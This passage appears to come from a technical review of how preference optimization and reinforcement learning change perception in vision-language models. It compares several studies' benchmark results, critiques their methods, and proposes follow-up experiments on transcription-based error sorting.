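Song and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two answers gives the encoder a more precise signal than SFT does. They mapped which parts of an image received the largest gradients, using pairs such as the one contrasting floral curtains with white ones. DPO's gradients were concentrated on the region the question asked about, while SFT's were scattered. This is expected because the opening words that the two answers share cancel in the DPO gradient, whereas SFT trains the model on those words too. When the prompt asked for a description of the whole photograph, the two methods' gradients were similarly spread out. The maps come from training on one example at a time, so they illustrate the explanation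 more than they test it.

The size of the language model also affected the encoder. After DPO, an encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than the same encoder trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. That difference is more than twice the gap between DPO and SFT.

A probe can find information that no language model would use, so Song and colleagues also gave the trained encoders to a new language model. They call the whole procedure Preference-Instructed Vision Optimization, or PIVOT. They train an encoder with one language model through the 3-million-example stage and DPO, then freeze it and connect it to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then train the new model on 737,000 examples. The table gives its accuracy with three versions of a 400-million-parameter SigLIP2 encoder.

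| Encoder given to the new language model | All 16 benchmarks | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 46.6% | 50.6% | 46.1% |
| After the first stage and SFT | 54.6% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 47.7% |
| After the first stage and DPO | 55.6% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 48.1% |

The new language model wasn't trained on these preference pairs, so it can't have learned from them how to choose between answers, and any gain must have come through the visual parts. The DPO version of the encoder beat an untreated SigLIP2 encoder with 2.5 times as many parameters, which scored 53.9%. Encoders trained in different ways, including some that had never been trained with text, also improved.

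### Better than SFT or better than before

In the table, the encoder scores 3.2 points higher after DPO than it did as Google released it, before the 3-million-example stage. With SFT in place of DPO, the gain was 2.2 points. The tables in Song and colleagues have no score for the encoder after that stage but before DPO, so they don't establish that DPO improved it. DPO could have left it almost unchanged while SFT made it worse.

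Some other results suggest that SFT damaged the model. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after SFT. Training on 20,000 pairs about images is unlikely to have added that much general knowledge, so SFT probably removed some. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the training data and MMLU, but the SFT model trained on the same questions and preferred answers.

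The benchmarks with images follow a similar pattern. With 3,000 pairs, DPO reached an average of 60.4%, compared with 56.4% for SFT. At the batch size used, that is about 12 training steps, and DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's. The DPO model can't have moved far from its starting point, so the starting point was probably close to 60%.

The preferred answers may have put SFT at a disadvantage, because many were long or contained special reasoning markers, unlike the short answers from the first stage. When Song and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than 30 words, DPO's average lead over SFT fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter language model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its lead on text and charts fell from 3.3 points to 0.1, but its lead on vision-centric questions stayed at 2.2.

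As the number of preference pairs grew, the ImageNet probe became more accurate after DPO but not after SFT. This suggests that DPO improved the encoder, because more DPO shouldn't have helped if it had merely avoided damage. But average accuracy on the image benchmarks fell from 61.0% with 20,000 pairs to 54.7% with 150,000 when the other settings stayed the same.

In the test with a new language model, Song and colleagues carried over the first layer of the trained projector along with the encoder, which also complicates the result. Their ablation lists a score of 52.4% for the trained encoder without that layer, the same as for the original encoder. The four category scores also match the original's, though in a different order, so the row may be a mislabeled copy of the baseline. If the label is right, the projector layer accounted for the whole gain. When they instead trained every parameter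 of the new model, including the encoder's, the original encoder reached 54.5% and the PIVOT version 55.2%, so ordinary training could supply most of what PIVOT had added.

A stricter criterion for answering "yes" can't always explain how the DPO models' answers differed from the SFT models' answers. After DPO, the smallest model confirmed 82.1% of the objects that were present on POPE, compared with 79.6% after SFT, and its "yes" answers were correct more often (93.7% compared with 89.7%). If it had only become more cautious, it would have confirmed fewer of the present objects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did confirm slightly fewer (80.0% compared with 81.0%), so part of its improvement could be due to caution.

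### Vision scores after reinforcement learning

Researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined three published training recipes that each apply SFT and then GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their "Frankenstein-style" analysis involves taking models apart and recombining their layers.

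Average accuracy on visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage, but that could come from better vision or better reasoning. Li, Li and Zhou therefore defined three separate scores. Let $\hat y(m, q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ about image $m$, let $b$ be a black image, and let $d$ be a written description of $m$. The vision score is the share of general questions for which

$$\hat y(m, q) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \hat y(b, q) \ne y$$

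so the model must be right with the image and wrong without it. The alignment score uses mathematical questions about images. It is the share for which the model is right both with the image and with the description plus a black image:

$$\hat y(m, q) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \hat y(b, d, q) = y$$

The reasoning score is plain accuracy on mathematics problems in text. Each cell below gives the original model's score, followed by its scores after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

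| Recipe | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

SFT raised the vision score in all three recipes. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in two of them, while alignment rose every time.

However, the vision score can fall even if the model's vision hasn't worsened. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 15 of those correctly with a black image too. Its vision score is 45. After training, it answers 65 correctly with the image, but it also guesses better and gets 25 of those right with a black image, so its score falls to 40. Conversely, better reasoning alone can raise the alignment score, because its questions require mathematics.

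Li, Li and Zhou also looked for the layers where the changes happened. To find the layers that vision depends on, they took pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped one image's visual tokens for the other's at a single layer. If the answer changed, the model was still using that information from the visual tokens at that layer. To find the layers that reasoning depends on, they skipped one layer at a time and counted errors on text problems. Recognizing objects depended mainly on the early third of the language model, reading and counting on the early and middle thirds, and reasoning on the late third.

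After reinforcement learning, the models' reasoning tokens attended more to the visual tokens, but only in the middle and late layers. The weight changes in those layers were also concentrated in fewer directions than after SFT. The training therefore seems to have changed how the models use the image while they reason, more than how they first process it.

Swapping layers between models gave less consistent results. When the researchers kept the early third of the SFT model and took the rest from the reinforcement-learning model, alignment rose by 3 to 5 points and reasoning by 1 to 4 over the SFT model in all three recipes. But in MMR1, copying only the early third from the reinforcement-learning model raised reasoning from 60 to 79, compared with 62 for the full reinforcement-learning model. Such a large, unexpected gain makes it hard to attribute the improvements to particular layers.

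In a final experiment, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning of OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen.

| Version | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Li, Li and Zhou's results don't support their conclusion that freezing the middle or late layers removes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. With the late third frozen, the model kept its whole gain in reasoning and six of the eight points in alignment. With the middle third frozen, alignment was unchanged and reasoning was higher. The clearest loss was in vision, which fell to 25 with the middle third frozen. The experiment does support the finding that reinforcement learning brought no gain in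 vision. The SFT model's scores are much lower here than in the earlier table, so the two tables probably come from different test settings.

### Sorting errors by stage before and after training

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages more cleanly by using tasks in which the image has an exact equivalent in text. In one task, the model receives a picture of a partly filled Sudoku grid and must write out the grid, then solve it. In the other, it must list the connections in a network diagram, then color the nodes so that no two connected nodes match.

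The model's written grid shows directly whether it perceived the image correctly. To measure reasoning separately, the researchers replace that grid with a correct one and let the model continue from there. An error can come from a wrong grid, wrong reasoning, or both.

On Sudoku, SFT raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points in Qwen3-VL and 44.8 in InternVL3.5, each with 2 billion parameters, but raised perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. GRPO, applied after SFT, also improved reasoning more than perception in both models and on both tasks.

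The perception score counts a whole grid as wrong if the model misreads a single digit. If a model reads each of the 81 squares correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it transcribes only about 0.02% of grids perfectly. Halving its error rate, so that it reads each square correctly 95% of the time, raises that to only 1.6%. The small gains therefore show that perception remained the obstacle to solving the task, but they may understate how much perception improved.

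For SFT, the cause was largely the length of the reasoning text, which left the transcription with only 2.5% of the tokens in the Sudoku answers. Giving the transcription more weight in the loss raised the share of puzzles solved by 10.0 to 13.8 percentage points. The same change didn't help GRPO. In Qwen3-VL on the network task, giving half the weight to the transcription lowered perception accuracy from 22.6% to 2.2%.

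Ordinary photographs have no exact transcription. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need one, called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). It starts from the set $F$ of benchmark questions that a model gets wrong and tries two kinds of help.

To test perception, a stronger model describes the image in detail without knowing the question. The original model then tries again with this description. $P$ is the set of errors that this fixes. To test reasoning, the original model writes its own description without knowing the question, and the stronger model answers from that. $R$ is the set of errors fixed this way, excluding any that the stronger model couldn't answer from the image itself. The shares

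$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \mathrm{RH} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

are the perceptual headroom and the reasoning headroom.

In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B was asked to read the equilibrium value of real GDP from an economics graph. It correctly identified the equilibrium as the point where the two curves cross, but it read the value as 500. When given a description of the graph from GPT-5.6 Luna, it chose the correct answer, 400. Some errors can be fixed by either better descriptions or stronger reasoning. On MMBench, each fixed 65% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors, so some errors were fixed by both.

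The more effective remedy depended on the model and the benchmark. On MME, better descriptions fixed 79% of Gemma 3 27B's errors and stronger reasoning fixed 51%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, better descriptions fixed 55% and stronger reasoning fixed 70%. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, all four models tested had more to gain from better perception than from better reasoning.

The method depends on how much of what a model perceives it includes in its written description. To test this, Yang and colleagues had models answer from their own descriptions instead of the images, and mean accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. A more serious problem is that a new attempt can succeed by luck. The descriptions come from two stronger models, so the original model gets at least two new attempts. On a four-option question, two independent guesses would fix 44% of errors. Models don't guess independently,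 but PARA would be more convincing with a control in which the model tries again with an unhelpful description.

Yang and colleagues then compared the headroom before training with the improvement from reinforcement learning. The improvement was smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom, and larger where reasoning accounted for more of the fixable errors. They conclude that current reinforcement learning exploits reasoning headroom better than perceptual headroom.

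The evidence for that trend is weak. The paper measures improvement relative to the starting score, which makes gains look larger on benchmarks where the model starts low. On MATH-Vision, GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 13.5% to 18.1%, a relative gain of 34%. The same 4.6 points on ScienceQA, where the model started at 86.1%, would be a gain of 5%. MATH-Vision also had the lowest perceptual headroom of the seven benchmarks for which the paper lists scores before and after GRPO. The other six show no downward trend for either of the two trained models. PARA also used only 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that answers 92% correctly leaves just 16 errors to sort.

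### How a reward reaches attention

Yang and colleagues explain the trend by following the gradient from the reward back to attention. When the model writes a word, the visual tokens contribute the mix

$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the attention on visual token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value vector. This mix affects the scores $z$ that the model gives to possible next words, and the training loss depends on those scores. By the chain rule,

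$$\nabla_a \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

Reading the factors from right to left, we see that the reward determines how the word scores should change, which determines how the visual mix should change, which determines how attention should change. No term in the loss compares the attention itself with a better pattern. Increasing the reward or shifting it toward words that depend on the image changes only the rightmost factor.

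The same holds for DPO, since its loss also depends only on answer probabilities. Suppose later layers can decode the color from the traffic light's value vector, so that one more unit of attention on the light would raise the log-odds of "red" over "green" by 2. Training that favors "red" then strengthens attention to the light. Until later layers can decode the color, more attention to the light doesn't change the answer probabilities, so the gradient for attention is zero.

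Rewards don't specify where a model should look, but they can still teach it indirectly. Pretraining also builds attention indirectly. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning on constructed plots to teach a model to find points, with no reward for attention.

To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of three existing methods. Vision-SR1 adds a reward for perception, and VPPO concentrates learning on words that depend on the image. Strengthening either didn't consistently produce larger gains on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom. The third method, OPAD, trains attention directly by preserving the attention patterns of successful answers and discouraging those of unsuccessful ones. As they strengthened OPAD, the disadvantage on benchmarks with high perceptual headroom shrank to about zero.

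OPAD didn't perform especially well overall, though. Yang and colleagues think this is because an answer can fail through bad reasoning although the model attended to the right place, and OPAD then discourages good attention. Their own method, group-relative attention distillation (GRAD), only ever pulls attention toward a good example. Among the answers that the model samples for one question, GRAD takes the one with the highest reward, and the shortest if several are tied. It then adds to the GRPO loss

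$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \max(-A_i, 0)\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_i \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{best}}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of answer $i$'s attention over the visual tokens, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far two distributions differ, and $I$ is the set of below-average answers. In the earlier traffic-light example, with two "red" answers and six "green" ones, each "green" answer has an $A$ of about −0.6. GRAD therefore pulls its attention toward that of the shorter "red" answer with a weight of 0.6.

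| Model | Training | PerceptionBench | VisNumBench | MATH-Vision | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 22.7 | 35.1 | 13.5 | 44.0 |
| | GRPO | 21.3 | 35.3 | 18.1 | 46.5 |
| | Vision-SR1 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 20.7 | 47.9 |
| | GRAD | 24.4 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 24.8 | 49.7 | 30.3 | 54.6 |
| | GRPO | 25.7 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 57.0 |
| | Vision-SR1 | 29.1 | 53.7 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
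| | GRAD | 27.9 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 59.5 |

GRAD had the best average for both models, but the choice of example mattered. With a randomly chosen answer as the target, the smaller model's average fell to 45.5, below GRPO's. GRAD's advantage over GRPO was about as large on MATH-Vision as on PerceptionBench, so it didn't help perception in particular. Vision-SR1, which rewards perception only through the model's output, beat GRAD on PerceptionBench with the larger model and on VisNumBench with the smaller one. Training attention directly can evidently improve visual performance, but the results don't show that it is necessary. Yang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

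They reapplied PARA after training the larger model and found that GRPO had lowered perceptual headroom on two of the seven benchmarks and GRAD on five. This directly compares fixable errors before and after training, but headroom is a share of the remaining errors. If better descriptions would fix 40 of a model's 100 errors and training corrects 20 of the other 60, headroom rises from 40% to 50% although perception hasn't changed. The raw number of perceptual errors would be easier to interpret.

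### Separate rewards for perception

When a reward depends only on the final answer, a model that reads an image correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake gets no credit for the reading. In 2,500 sampled answers per setting, Wu, Lin and colleagues found that the reward had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception and 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning. They argue that GRPO therefore gives a noisier training signal for perception than for reasoning.

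How strongly the reward signals correct perception depends on which stage fails more often. Suppose a model perceives correctly 60% of the time, reasons correctly 30% of the time, and gets a reward only when it does both. If the two are independent, the reward has a correlation of 0.38 with perception and 0.72 with reasoning. Swapping the two rates swaps the correlations. For a question that needs hardly any reasoning, such as the color of a traffic light, a reward for the right answer is practically a reward for perception. The weak signal for perception is therefore mainly a problem in tasks that need long reasoning, such as Sudoku.

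The correlation with reasoning may also be inflated. For this calculation, Wu, Lin and colleagues judged the reasoning against the model's own transcription. A misread Sudoku often has no solution, and in those cases the reasoning could not be counted as correct.

Their remedy combines the two rewards. With $a$ equal to 1 for a correct final answer and $a_p$ equal to 1 for a correct transcription, the model earns

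$$R = \alpha\, a_p + (1 - \alpha)\, a$$

In most settings, giving the perception reward some weight produced the best final accuracy, up to 6.0 points above ordinary GRPO, but too much weight made reasoning worse. The gain was 2.2 points when a teacher model's judgment replaced the correct transcription as the measure of perception. On ordinary visual reasoning benchmarks, the perception reward added at most 1.3 points.

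A combined reward still applies to the whole model. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) rewarded different parts separately. They point out that under GRPO, a wrong answer penalizes the encoder even if it supplied all the information the language model needed, and a lucky correct answer reinforces the encoder even if it left out some of that information.

Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO) gives the model a checklist of short questions about visible facts, such as the length marked on a side of a triangle. The model's answers to the checklist determine the updates to the encoder, while its final answers to the original problems determine the updates to the projector and the language model, as in GRPO. The checklist reward is positive if more than 70% of the answers are right and negative otherwise, and its size depends on how much evidence there is.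 Three right answers out of three give a reward of 0.52, while nine out of ten give 0.77, because a perfect score on only three questions could more easily be luck.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, using low-rank adapters in all three parts of the model. Average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks was 33.6% before training, 35.2% after GRPO and 37.2% after MSPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.9%, 42.0% and 44.0%.

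The extra labeled questions that MSPO receives and GRPO doesn't are not enough to explain MSPO's lead, because they helped only when they trained the encoder alone. Training all parts together on the checklist and the original problems gave an accuracy of only 34.0%, lower than with GRPO. Sending the checklist reward to the projector as well as the encoder gave 35.4%.

On new geometry problems, the MSPO model gave 7,084 correct checklist answers, 175 (about 2.5%) more than the next best method. It had practiced on questions of this kind, so some of the gain could reflect familiarity with the format. Cho and colleagues also sorted the answers to these problems by whether the perception and the final answer were right. Compared with GRPO, MSPO produced more answers in which both were right and fewer in every other category. A trainable encoder can evidently improve when its reward depends on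 what it perceives.

### Why the results differ

The studies of reinforcement learning seem to contradict the DPO study, but they compare different things.

| Work | Training | Compared with | Measure of vision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DPO, also GRPO | SFT | Probes on the visual parts | Up to about 2 points better |
| Li, Li and Zhou | SFT, then GRPO | Earlier stages of the same model | Questions answered correctly only with the image | After GRPO, higher in one recipe and lower in two |
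| Wu, Lin and colleagues | SFT, then GRPO | Earlier stages of the same model | Exact transcription | Smaller gains than in reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | GRPO | The original model | Share of errors that a better description fixes | Improved on two of seven benchmarks |
| Cho and colleagues | GRPO with a separate perception reward | Other reinforcement learning | Visual checklist | More correct answers |

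The choice between DPO and GRPO explains less of the difference in results than it seems to. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and with SFT for 1,500 steps each. The encoder from the GRPO model scored 53.9% on the ImageNet probe, compared with 52.0% for the SFT model, and was 1.8 points better at labeling patches. DPO had the same advantage. GRPO therefore appears to help vision when its encoder is probed against one trained with SFT, but appears unhelpful when the model's answers are compared with those it gave before GRPO. DPO might well appear unhelpful too if its answers were compared in this way.

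Probing a model's encoder and testing the model's answers can also give different results. After training, the encoder may separate a thousand kinds of object slightly better without helping the language model read a Sudoku grid. The language model may also extract more information from the grid even if the encoder hasn't changed.

Perceptual headroom can persist even when the encoder is trained. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-VL, and headroom didn't fall on most benchmarks after GRPO. A model can also improve on visual questions while its encoder is frozen, so such an improvement is not enough to show that the encoder improved. Song and colleagues tested a LLaVA model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences while its encoder was frozen, and it scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts than a version trained with SFT.

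The training data also differ. A pair that contrasts floral curtains with white ones pushes the encoder to separate the two. The three recipes in Li, Li and Zhou mix visual tasks with mathematics, where a model can often increase its reward by reasoning better about what it already perceives. The results from training without images fit this explanation, since much of the gain on ordinary problems didn't depend on the real images.

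None of these five studies sorts a model's errors by stage before and after DPO. The method of Wu, Lin and colleagues would be easy to adapt for this. Researchers could build some pairs in which the rejected answer misreads one square of the grid, and others in which it transcribes the grid correctly but gives the wrong solution. They could then measure transcription and reasoning separately before DPO, after DPO, and after SFT on the preferred answers, counting errors per square to detect small improvements. Probing the encoder at the same three points would supply the baseline missing from the comparison between DPO and SFT.
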